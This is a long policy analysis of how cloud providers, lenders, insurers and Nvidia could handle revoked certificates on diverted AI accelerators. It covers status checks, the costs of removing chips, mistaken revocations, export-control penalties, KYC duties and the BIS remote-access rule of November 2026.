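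Since version 137, desktop Firefox has been able to check a web certificate without contacting its issuer, so an outage at the issuer no longer forces a choice between soft-fail and hard-fail. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how the browser downloads a compressed record of all revoked web certificates and updates it every 12 hours, using an average of 300 kilobytes a day. Chrome also downloads a list, but by Mozilla's count it contains only about 1% of revocations.

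A list would suit accelerators well. Even if Nvidia revoked a million chips, a plain file of their certificate numbers, at 20 bytes each, would be only 20 megabytes. A cloud that downloaded a signed copy every day could check its whole fleet even during an outage, and Nvidia would no longer see who was checking which chip.

Ignoring revocation is a more lasting problem for chips than for websites. A web certificate is valid for at most 398 days, so one that a browser wrongly accepts will soon expire. Intel has published a sample result for Blackwell chips in which the chip's certificates expire on 31 December 9999. If that date is typical, expiry will never remove a smuggled chip from service.

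### The price of stopping for an hour

If a provider rents out 10,000 GPUs at $3 an hour and stops them all for an hour because the status service is down, it loses $30,000 in rent, not counting any refunds or lost work. The loss would be $20,000 at $2 an hour and $50,000 at $5.

When the concern is diversion, stopping the whole fleet is clearly not worth it, because the provider avoids very little by doing so. If one eight-chip server in the fleet has been revoked since its last check, it earns $24 in an extra hour of service. With daily checks and stored answers, the extra hour raises the longest delay from 48 hours to 49.

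If a provider always kept using chips when its revocation queries went unanswered, anyone able to block the queries could keep a revoked chip running indefinitely. Browsers have the same problem with revoked certificates. A sensible compromise is to require an answer before buying or listing a chip, when a day's delay would do little harm, and to allow more time once the chip is in service. A chip in service could keep running normally for, say, three days after its last valid answer. The provider would then stop renting it to new customers, and after a week would start moving existing tenants to other machines.

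Confidential computing calls for a stricter rule, because a leaked key can expose a customer's data immediately. In its standard setup, Intel's attestation service already hard-fails: if Nvidia's remote service is unavailable, Intel returns an error instead of the signed result the customer needs. Intel advises customers to build in retries. Nvidia's service has a separate error code, 5001, for a failed status query, so a provider's software can tell an outage from a revocation.

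### A graded response

Suppose the smuggled server got into a provider's pool before anyone reported it, and a daily check shows that one of its chips has been revoked. The provider should first stop offering the server to new customers while staff confirm the result, since this costs almost nothing.

To confirm a revocation, cloud providers repeat the query with a new nonce, preferably over a different network connection. They query the chip's own certificate separately, in case the revocation concerns one higher in the chain. They also need to identify which chip failed, because Intel's format gives a single pass or fail for up to eight GPUs and lists the details for each chip underneath. Finally, they look for a reason code and ask Nvidia what it means.

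If a chip was revoked because its key leaked, any tenant processing confidential data on it should stop at once. A diverted chip still computes correctly and poses no immediate danger to the tenant, so the provider can offer an equivalent server and agree on a time to copy the data across. The provider should get legal advice before allowing more than a short delay, since knowingly renting out a diverted chip can lead to penalties.

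Once the tenant has left, the provider disconnects the server from the network and locks it away. Returning it to the seller would put it back on the market and might also break export rules. The provider should ask the authorities before erasing the disks, because that could destroy evidence, although the tenant's files are probably of little interest to an investigation into how the server was smuggled.

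The most useful evidence will probably be the purchase contract, invoices, shipping papers, the seller's account details and photographs of the serial-number labels. The provider should also save the complete OCSP response. Nvidia's service signs and dates it, so the provider can later prove what status it received and when.

The provider should report any confirmed failure to Nvidia and any suspected diversion to BIS. It should do this before confronting the seller, because investigators may already be watching the seller.

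### One chip in a training cluster

Removing a chip is much more disruptive when it is part of a large training run. Developers divide the work among many GPUs, which exchange results after each step before starting the next. If one chip is removed, the others cannot complete the exchange, and the whole run usually stops. The operator then replaces the server and restarts from the last saved copy of the model.

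Suppose a run on 1,024 GPUs saves its progress every hour and takes 15 minutes to restart. An unplanned server removal loses 30 minutes of work on average, plus the restart time. That is 768 GPU-hours across the cluster, or about $2,300 at $3 per GPU-hour. If the operator waits for the next save before replacing the server, the run loses only the restart time, which costs about $770. If there is no spare server, the other chips may sit idle, which costs more than $3,000 an hour.

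The revoked chip earns $3 an hour, so a rule that automatically removes it at once could cost a lawful tenant hundreds of times what it denies the smuggler in that hour. It is usually better to wait until the tenant's job next saves its progress, unless a leaked key has put data at risk.

### The cost of mistaken revocations

A chip might be revoked by mistake if an auditor miscounts a rack or a clerk enters the wrong serial number. No chipmaker appears to have published an error rate for revocations, so the table below uses assumed rates for a fleet of 10,000 GPUs. Each mistake takes a different eight-chip server out of service for 14 days, which loses about $8,100 in rent, and interrupts one training run, which costs the $2,300 given above.

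| Chips wrongly revoked in a year | Number of mistakes | Yearly cost | Yearly cost if a notice period prevents 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | $10,400 | $1,040 |
| 0.1% | 10 | $104,000 | $10,400 |
| 1% | 100 | $1.04 million | $104,000 |

Fully rented, this fleet would earn about $263 million a year, so even the 1% rate would cost only 0.4% of revenue. But a small neocloud with eight servers would lose an eighth of its capacity for two weeks from a single error.

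Most of the revocations an honest provider sees could also be mistakes. Suppose five of its 10,000 chips were diverted, and Nvidia wrongly revokes another ten, the 0.1% rate. Two out of three revocations would then be wrong. The provider still has to act on all of them, but it has good reason to investigate before it treats a supplier as a smuggler.

A notice period of about 14 days would give owners time to send photographs, invoices or a fresh attestation, or to let an inspector visit. Meanwhile, the issuer could put the certificate on hold. Providers would refuse to buy the chip or start new rentals of it, but existing tenants could keep using it. A two-week delay matters little if finding the chip took months. A smuggler could use the time to move the server, but could not easily sell it to any provider that checks.

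A second confirmation could reduce errors further. If an audit wrongly reports 1% of chips missing, and an independent check would repeat the error one time in 20, the combined rate is 0.05%. The second check should use different evidence, such as a signed response from the chip at its permitted site, because two inspectors who use the same faulty sales record will make the same mistake.

Errors could also come in batches. If Nvidia wrongly revoked a higher certificate that covered the whole fleet, an automatic shutdown would cost the provider $720,000 a day. As a simple safeguard, the provider could suspend automatic removals and call Nvidia if more than, say, 1% of the fleet fails on the same day.

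## What providers gain and lose by refusing

False alarms cost an honest provider little. A correct revocation can cost it more, because it may have to give up a server that works perfectly and earns rent. If money were all that mattered, a provider would refuse a diverted chip when

*p* × *L* > *G*

A provider is better off financially refusing to host a revoked chip when *p* is greater than *G* / *L*, where *G* is the income it gives up by refusing, *p* is the chance of getting caught if it keeps the chip in service, and *L* is what getting caught would cost.

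### One server for one year

Suppose a neocloud bought a smuggled $300,000 server before anyone reported it missing, and a check now shows that Nvidia has revoked the server's eight H100s. The neocloud can take the server out of service, or it can ignore the result and keep running the server for another year.

In mid-October 2026 customers were paying neoclouds $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53, but the lower figure comes from completed rentals. Utilisation is the share of hours in which a paying customer has the server. The consultancy IntuitionLabs uses 80–90% in a cost estimate, so 85% seems reasonable. A year has 8,760 hours, so the server earns

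8 × 8,760 × 0.85 × $2.74 ≈ $163,000

Switching it off would save electricity, cooling and repairs. If these come to $23,000 a year, *G* is about $140,000.

*Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, puts the maximum US civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For this server, the maximum is $600,000. Adding $100,000 for lawyers brings the loss, *L*, to $700,000. *L* excludes the price of the server because the neocloud loses the server whether it refuses the chips or gets caught with them. Refusal therefore pays if the chance of getting caught within the year is above 140,000 / 700,000, or 20%.

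That result depends heavily on what else the provider could lose. A neocloud with 10,000 GPUs, at the same rent and utilisation, takes in about $204 million a year. If getting caught also cost it a tenth of that revenue, because a supplier or lender stopped doing business with it, the threshold would fall below 1%. Hyperscalers charge more (at least $6.88 an hour on demand, according to IntuitionLabs in September 2026) but have far more business at risk. The $1 billion in the last row of the table below is an assumption.

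| Provider and consequence | Income from keeping the server | Loss if caught | Chance of getting caught above which refusal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud, a fifth of the maximum penalty | $140,000 | $220,000 | 64% |
| Neocloud, the maximum penalty | $140,000 | $700,000 | 20% |
| Neocloud with 10,000 GPUs, maximum penalty and a tenth of a year's revenue | $140,000 | $21.1 million | 0.7% |
| Hyperscaler, $1 billion in lost business | $387,000 | $1 billion | 0.04% |

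Nobody has published an estimate of *p* for a cloud that keeps a diverted chip. *p* is probably higher for a revoked chip than for other smuggled chips, because the manufacturer already knows which chip to look for. Any tenant, lender or buyer who attests the chip could expose it.

*G* moves with the rental market. At the advertised $3.53, the 20% threshold rises to 27%. At the original rent but with the server idle half the time, it falls to about 10%. The market can move this much quite quickly. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that once the newer Blackwell chips shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away". But the research firm SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s, which are Hopper chips, as sold out from February to April 2026. Rents on longer contracts rose from $1.45–2.00 an hour in December 2025 to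 $2.10–2.70 in April. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. Refusing a revoked chip costs a provider most in a shortage, which is also when smuggled servers are easiest to rent out.

The threshold also depends on how many diverted servers a provider holds. A neocloud with 10,000 GPUs and 100 diverted servers would earn $14 million a year from those servers. The maximum penalty grows in proportion, to $60 million, but the lost tenth of revenue stays the same, so the threshold rises from 0.7% to about 17%. The risk of losing business is therefore a strong deterrent for a provider with one diverted server but a much weaker one for a provider with many.

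All this assumes that the neocloud already owns the server. Refusing before the purchase costs much less, because the company can usually buy a lawful server instead and lose only the discount. If the smuggled server is $60,000 cheaper, and getting caught would mean losing the $300,000 machine as well as the $700,000, the company does better on average by refusing whenever the chance of getting caught over the server's life is above 6%. This is another reason to put the strictest check before payment.

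### Penalties and what a provider knows

Greenberg Traurig says that most US export controls impose strict liability, so a company can break them without knowing or intending it. Knowing violations carry heavier penalties. Criminal penalties reach $1 million, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years, though prosecutors generally reserve these for the worst cases. The government can also deny a company the right to receive US exports or place it on the Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending it controlled goods without a licence. Either could put a company whose business is renting out Nvidia chips out of business.

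The guide also warns companies that only house their tenants' servers and may have assumed that export rules did not apply to them. The controls stay with the hardware permanently, and a diverted GPU may carry a "taint" that makes later use or transfer a violation.

Checking also creates a legal risk, because a company breaks US export rules if it goes ahead with a transaction knowing that someone has violated them. A provider that has read a notice of revocation for diversion can no longer claim ignorance. Some providers may therefore prefer not to check, but this is a poor defence because the rules count wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge. Greenberg Traurig notes that an operator that fails to follow up red flags usually cannot excuse itself by blaming an intermediary for failing to obtain information. But a small company that has never heard of the status service is hardly avoiding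 it wilfully. That excuse will get weaker if checking becomes common.

In real cases, the people who moved the chips have faced the most serious consequences. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and of H200s, which are similar chips with more memory. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. The department had also charged two other men with related offences, but neither had been convicted at that point.

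A cloud provider that accidentally rents out one diverted server is a much less attractive target for prosecutors, and it may have more to fear from lenders, customers and Nvidia than from the courts.

### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

Hyperscalers buy new hardware in bulk, directly from chipmakers and server manufacturers. They have little reason to buy used servers from brokers, so they are unlikely to own diverted chips. They would lose almost nothing by promising to refuse revoked chips. For the same reason, the promise would keep few smuggled chips out of service, although it could give smaller clouds a standard to copy.

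Neoclouds are more varied. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) counted more than 100 providers in the rental market and found that many newer ones lacked even basic security certificates. Some neoclouds buy straight from Nvidia's partners. Others may buy through intermediaries or second-hand, particularly when new chips are scarce, and a diverted server can enter a fleet more easily through these purchases.

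Most of the large neoclouds also run on borrowed money. *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026), a summary of analysts' reports on the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius generally have debt ratios above 90%. Depreciation takes about half of their revenue and interest another fifth. Scrapping working servers would hurt a company in that position, but frightening its lenders would hurt it more.

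Those loans are increasingly secured by the chips and the contracts to rent them out. In July 2026, Nebius borrowed $775 million against GPUs it had already deployed and the income customers had contracted to pay (Stanciuc, *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs*, 2026). CoreWeave is raising a six-year, $4.3 billion loan to buy Nvidia equipment for its contract with Meta, and has received more than $8 billion in orders from investors (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*, 2026).

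Good collateral lowers the interest CoreWeave pays on that loan. The loan yields about 7.6%, while the company's unsecured bonds yield about 16%, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). On $4.3 billion, the gap comes to about $360 million a year. Much of it reflects Meta's promise to pay, not the resale value of the GPUs. Still, CoreWeave had already raised $29 billion of debt in 2026 before this loan, so anything that made lenders doubt its hardware would be very expensive.

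### Who could make refusal normal

Lenders have a stake in whether they could rent out or sell the chips if a borrower failed. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion facility of August 2026 runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). Repayment in the final two years therefore depends partly on finding new customers for used GPUs. If other clouds and large tenants refused revoked chips, a revoked GPU would be poor collateral for those years.

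*Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the lenders behind a $5 billion debt facility for xAI have the right to take over its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster and rent it to other companies until they have recovered their money. McNulty argues that the value of such a cluster depends on its condition and on the staff who run it, neither of which lenders can easily see. They can, however, check revocation status with just a query. A loan agreement could require a signed status report for every chip at closing and at intervals afterwards, and oblige the borrower to replace any chip that fails the check. The reports would have to be repeated because chips break and are replaced. McNulty cites a failure rate of roughly 9% a year for data-centre GPUs, so hundreds of chips in a fleet of 10,000 could be replacements within a year.

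Insurers could ask for the same report before they cover a used server against later revocation. If one in 1,000 such servers turned out to be diverted and became worthless, the average loss on a $300,000 server would be $300. At one in 100, it would be $3,000. Lower premiums for hardware with a clean check and complete papers would give even careless buyers a reason to run the check and ask for the papers. Covering the loss of a server would be easier to justify than covering fines, because covering fines might encourage the conduct they are meant to deter.

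Large customers already influence how clouds behave. Greenberg Traurig reports that investors, lenders and major tenants increasingly expect documented compliance for GPU hosting. According to Patel and colleagues, businesses that rent from anyone other than a hyperscaler examine the provider more strictly, and most of them end up renting from CoreWeave. These businesses could easily ask for revocation results as part of that examination. The effect on the rest of the market would probably be weak, because many small clouds still lack the security certificates that customers have wanted for years. Some of these clouds were on AMD's own list of cloud partners when Patel and colleagues checked.

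Nvidia can put more pressure on clouds than any of these, because it decides who gets new chips and who counts as a partner. Its new tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds already relies on that power. A rule that partners must not own or rent out revoked chips would affect most neoclouds that hope to expand. The threat is strongest in a shortage and weaker when unsold servers are easy to find. But Nvidia makes its money by selling to these companies, and The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes their financial weakness as a danger to Nvidia too. Nvidia may hesitate to cut off a large customer over a few servers with revoked chips.

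### Objections from industry

One objection is that refusal could burden honest companies that have already passed every check. Rudometkin, the seller of Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin on 30 November 2026 that customers with proper screening and background checks now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance". Rudometkin worried about slower business and about "vilifying an entire region", but supported safeguards that keep out bad actors. The complaint was mainly about new US licensing rules for exports to Malaysia and four other countries, but it also applies to refusal if every failed check leads to weeks of correspondence.

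Delay is very costly for a company with large debts. The analysts summarised by 中财网 calculate that a neocloud project stops covering its cost of capital if delivery slips by one quarter. The neocloud with 10,000 GPUs would lose about $51 million in rent over that quarter. The status check adds almost no delay, but resolving a doubtful result can be slow. Letting the provider go ahead if the chipmaker misses a deadline to answer would resolve most of the objection about delay. A clean result could save time if BIS or Nvidia accepted it in place of some paperwork.

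Providers also worry about their tenants. A cloud that takes back a server partway through a contract may owe refunds or damages, and a tenant who has lost a week of training will be unhappy no matter who was at fault for the smuggling. New contracts can allow the provider to swap a revoked server for an equivalent one after a set notice period. Existing contracts may not, which is a good reason to announce a refusal policy well before it takes effect.

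The fear of a remote off-switch is harder to answer. Revocation leaves the chip running, but if every cloud, lender and insurer refused revoked chips, an owner could lose most of a chip's commercial value because of a decision by Nvidia, perhaps under orders from the US government. Foreign governments could reasonably ask whether a trade dispute might one day be grounds for revocation. Narrow published grounds, a notice period and an appeal to someone outside Nvidia would reduce the risk of abuse but not remove it, since the US government could change the grounds. Some customers will want chips from suppliers outside US control for this reason alone.

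Each provider that refuses revoked accelerators makes it slightly more profitable for rivals not to check, because refusals lower the price of smuggled servers. Suppose the price of a server falls from $300,000 to $200,000. A provider that doesn't check and earns $140,000 a year from the server then recovers its money in about 17 months instead of 26. Partial refusal still does some good, because the smuggler receives $100,000 less per server. It works best if the providers that don't check are small, or if they need something from Nvidia or from a lender that insists on the check.

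### When the buyer acted in good faith

A provider can do everything right and still end up with a diverted chip. Suppose the neocloud ran a full check, got a result of "good" for all eight chips, kept the invoices and paid $300,000. Six months later, an audit finds that the server should be in another country, and Nvidia revokes its chips.

The law on stolen goods is only a rough guide to diversion cases. A thief usually cannot pass on ownership, so the buyer has to return the goods to the owner. In most diversion cases the seller did own the server, and no one is seeking its return. The buyer owns the server but may not be able to use it lawfully.

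The seller is the natural party to pay, because it was best placed to know where the server came from. Greenberg Traurig advises data centres to get certificates of compliance from everyone in the supply chain, and to write warranties and indemnities into leases with tenants who bring their own GPUs. A buyer of used servers could demand similar terms, but a broker that sells smuggled servers may have shut down by the time the buyer complains. Holding back part of the price helps a little. If the neocloud withheld $60,000 for a year and Nvidia revoked the chips just before the year ended, the neocloud would have earned about $140,000 by then and would still be about $100,000 short.

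Nvidia could compensate buyers, which would encourage it to find missing chips quickly and to avoid mistakes. But compensation would also give Nvidia a reason not to revoke chips at all, and a smuggler could sell servers to an accomplice who posed as an innocent buyer and claimed the money.

The fairest rule probably depends on when Nvidia revoked the chips. If they were already revoked when the provider bought them, the provider should bear the loss, because a simple check would have prevented it. If they were revoked later and the provider has a signed record from the day of purchase showing their status as "good", it should not be fined, and its first claim should be against the seller.

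Where the seller has vanished, BIS could let the provider keep using the server. US export rules already allow a company to ask for permission to deal with unlawfully exported goods. The provider would have to be in a permitted country, identify the seller, hand over its records and accept regular location checks, and Nvidia would need some way to mark the chips as cleared. However, smugglers could still get a good price from honest buyers, since those buyers would run little risk. A fee of perhaps a fifth of the server's price would keep buyers careful without ruining them. A provider that discovered a diverted chip would also have more reason to report it than under a rule that took the whole server, which would cost the provider $300,000.

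## How chip checks fit with know-your-customer duties

A cloud provider whose chips all have valid certificates still has to find out who is renting them. Banks use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep out money launderers, establishing who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the account for. A cloud provider runs a KYC check to learn who is using a computer and a status check to learn whether the computer's chips have been revoked, and either check can pass while the other fails.

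| | Chip passes the status check | Chip fails the status check |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer passes KYC** | A university rents a lawfully sold server | A university unknowingly rents a smuggled server |
| **Customer fails KYC** | A front company for a Chinese AI lab rents lawfully exported chips | The same front company rents a smuggled server |

Suppose a university rents a server through a marketplace. The university has a real address, its own bank account and a harmless research project, but even a thorough check of the university would not show where the server came from. The server's owner is also the marketplace's customer, and a know-your-customer check on the owner might reveal a company registered last month that cannot show where it bought the hardware.

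Chip checks do not help against the front company. Suppose it is registered in Singapore and rents 1,000 H100s that one of Nvidia's partners lawfully sold to a cloud in Norway. The Chinese lab uses the chips over the internet, so they never leave Norway. Every certificate is therefore "good", and a location check passes too. Many Chinese developers rely on capacity rented abroad, according to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026).

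### Proposals and rules since 2023

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that export controls on chips leave a gap because a company that cannot buy chips can still rent them. To close it, they proposed that providers identify customers that use enough computing power to train a frontier model, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and other researchers gave providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. A provider that refused to host revoked chips would be enforcing a rule, but against the owner of the hardware rather than the customer renting it.

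The US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained certain powerful AI models. The proposal rested partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule. It would have covered American providers and their resellers, but not the independent foreign neoclouds that now worry BIS most.

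KYC also entered the export rules in January 2026, when BIS set conditions for licences to sell certain AI chips to China. Under those conditions (Federal Register, 2026), the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, and applicants must list certain remote users. A seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to US customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country. Because the laboratory handles the chips, it could also save each one's device certificate. BIS would then have a record linking a licence to particular chips. An issuer would need that record before it could revoke them.

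Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled hardware. The House passed it in January 2026. In November, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) described this bill or a similar one as likely to move forward. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it among legislation on the way. If it is not law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

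### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS did not wait for the Act. In 2009 it had advised that providing cloud computing was not subject to US export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in a third country could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could lawfully have shipped to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the new rule's purpose as closing off this way around the limits on shipping. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.)

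The rule controls the hardware and places few limits on the rental service. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a restricted customer. A restricted customer is a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A front company in Singapore is therefore restricted if its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

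#### Whom it binds

The licence requirement covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It therefore applies to Nvidia, the companies that build and distribute its servers, and anyone who later passes the chips on. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who directly and indirectly owns them.

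A data centre can also come under the rule when its customers change. Suppose the Norwegian cloud bought its H100s for local customers, and the seller had no reason to expect anything else. If the cloud later signs a large contract with a Chinese lab, the cloud itself needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale. A controlled chip also stays under the rule when it is built into a foreign-made server.

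#### How many chips count as significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros, so

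TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The newer B200 is more than twice as fast, so a customer reaches the threshold with fewer than half as many.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

Renting 758 H100s at $2.74 an hour each costs about $18 million a year. Few ordinary customers spend that much, but it is a small sum for a leading AI lab. Running at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, these chips would perform about 10^25 operations in a year. Biden's order would have made developers report training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

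BIS counts computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud that rented 400 H100s to a Chinese customer at each of two linked sites would be providing about 12.7 million TPP and would need a licence. If the customer rented 400 from each of two unrelated clouds, neither cloud would reach the licensing threshold. Training one large model across both might be awkward, but the customer could easily run finished models that way. Neither cloud would know about the other unless the customer told it.

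#### Existing services and the five countries

A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to restricted customers has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it must stop or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case, and a provider that applies before the deadline could still miss it if BIS is slow. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

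Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. This part of the rule is closest in purpose to a status check, since it concerns where chips end up.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The details may change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together.

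The rule has already made device certificates more useful, although BIS's summary of it does not mention them. It has put more second-hand servers on the market, and buyers have more reason to check where those servers came from. According to *No Red Flags*, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Stan's *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026) reports that GPU Mart attributes a surge in sales of B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, to the rule. The article also cites a vendor in Shenzhen who sells to Russians and Iranians.

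### Nvidia's reported cap on Chinese business

On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told its data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to Stan's account of the report, the quota applies only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports the same quota.

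A provider can meet the cap without meeting the BIS rule. If Nvidia measures the cap in chips, a cloud with 10,000 H100s could stay within it while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times as many as it takes to exceed the BIS threshold. A cloud with 1,000 H100s that rented 700 to Chinese companies would break the cap but stay below the threshold. A provider has to know its customers' ultimate owners to apply either limit, and neither limit covers whether the chips themselves are lawful.

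A cap on rentals may make smuggling more attractive. Downing says the black-market price of a rack of B300s has surged to $2.8 million, and some Chinese developers will presumably pay more for hardware at home if they can rent less abroad. Restrictions on customers therefore work better alongside checks on chips.

### When a revocation gives a provider "knowledge"

A company's legal duties can depend on what it knows about chips as well as customers. General Prohibition Ten of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) bans going ahead with a transaction despite a known export violation. The banned activities include selling, buying, financing, storing, using and servicing, so the rule can apply to a neocloud that owns a diverted server, a colocation company that houses it and a bank that lends against it.

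Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true, as well as wilful avoidance of the facts. That definition is settled, but no regulation, court decision or BIS guidance appears to address whether a revoked certificate gives a provider knowledge, so what follows is inference from the definition.

| What the provider has learned | Probable effect |
|---|---|
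| Nvidia revoked the chip because its key leaked | Very weak evidence of an export violation |
| Nvidia revoked the chip and gave no reason | A warning sign, so the provider should ask Nvidia why |
| Nvidia revoked the chip because an auditor found it missing | Possibly knowledge, depending on where the chip was allowed to go |
| BIS or Nvidia confirms that someone exported the chip unlawfully | Almost certainly knowledge |

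A missing chip is a difficult case because its owner may have moved it lawfully. A company that moved a server between two permitted countries and forgot to tell Nvidia may have broken a contract but not export law. Nvidia's notice would therefore be more useful if it included where the chip was supposed to be and what Nvidia believed had happened.

The legal weight of a revocation also depends on how often the issuer is wrong. In the earlier example of a fleet with five diverted chips and ten mistaken revocations, only one in three revoked chips was diverted. That is not a high probability, but it is enough to justify a question. If a notice period prevented nine of the ten mistakes, five out of six revocations would be correct, and a provider that ignored one would be in a much weaker legal position.

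A provider that has never checked Nvidia's status service may be able to plead ignorance, because a notice on Nvidia's server probably does not legally count as notice to everyone affected. Publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, does count, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that it missed an addition to the Entity List. If BIS published the serial numbers of diverted chips there, ignorance would be a much weaker excuse.

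#### Data centres already operating

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already had to decide what to do about chips that were in use when their legal status came into doubt. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which BIS dated 31 May, confirms that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, even when those companies are outside China. Some exporters had apparently been unsure whether BIS still enforced this requirement, so data centres around the world could have been running chips exported without a licence.

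BIS added that, until further notice, "bona fide" data-centre operators need not stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of chips because of the guidance. These words overlap heavily with the verbs in General Prohibition Ten. BIS had probably realised that the guidance could otherwise give many operators knowledge of past violations and force them to shut down working machines.

Suppose a colocation company houses H100s that a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary imported without a licence in 2024, and Nvidia now revokes them for that reason. If the colocation company has otherwise followed the rules, it could make a good case under the guidance for keeping them running. The neocloud that bought the smuggled $300,000 server could not make the same case, because someone moved the server to a forbidden place, which was unlawful before the guidance and independently of it.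 The guidance also doesn't mention buying or selling chips, so it gives little assurance to a provider about to acquire a revoked one.

It is also unclear whether the relief survives the November rule, which Morrison Foerster says makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. An operator that depends on the May guidance should ask BIS whether it still applies. Even so, BIS has shown that it will let honest operators keep using chips with a doubtful history, which strengthens the case for a similar permission when a provider discovers that a chip it bought in good faith was diverted.

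### One record for both checks

Most providers probably keep customer information in a sales system and chip information in an engineering one. A provider would need a record that combines the two to see that a revoked chip is serving a particular tenant, or that a customer is about to cross the BIS threshold.

| Part of the record | Source | Who needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, its owners and its ultimate parent | KYC documents | The provider's compliance staff |
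| Owner and seller of the server | Purchase, listing or hosting contract | Compliance staff and lenders |
| Chip model, serial number and device certificate | Attestation | Engineers and Nvidia |
| Location | Inspection or location check | Engineers, auditors and Nvidia |
| Certificate status and date of the answer | OCSP | Engineers, Nvidia, lenders and the tenant using the chip |

The provider would open an entry for each chip before buying or listing it, and fill in everything except the customer. At this stage it would also run KYC checks on the seller, even if the seller is well known. According to Stan's article on the cap, prosecutors have charged several senior employees of Super Micro, a large server maker, with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China. When a customer signs up, the provider would identify the customer's ultimate parent and screen it against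 government lists. The provider would then link the customer to the rented chips, and repeat the check when the customer's ownership or the hardware changes.

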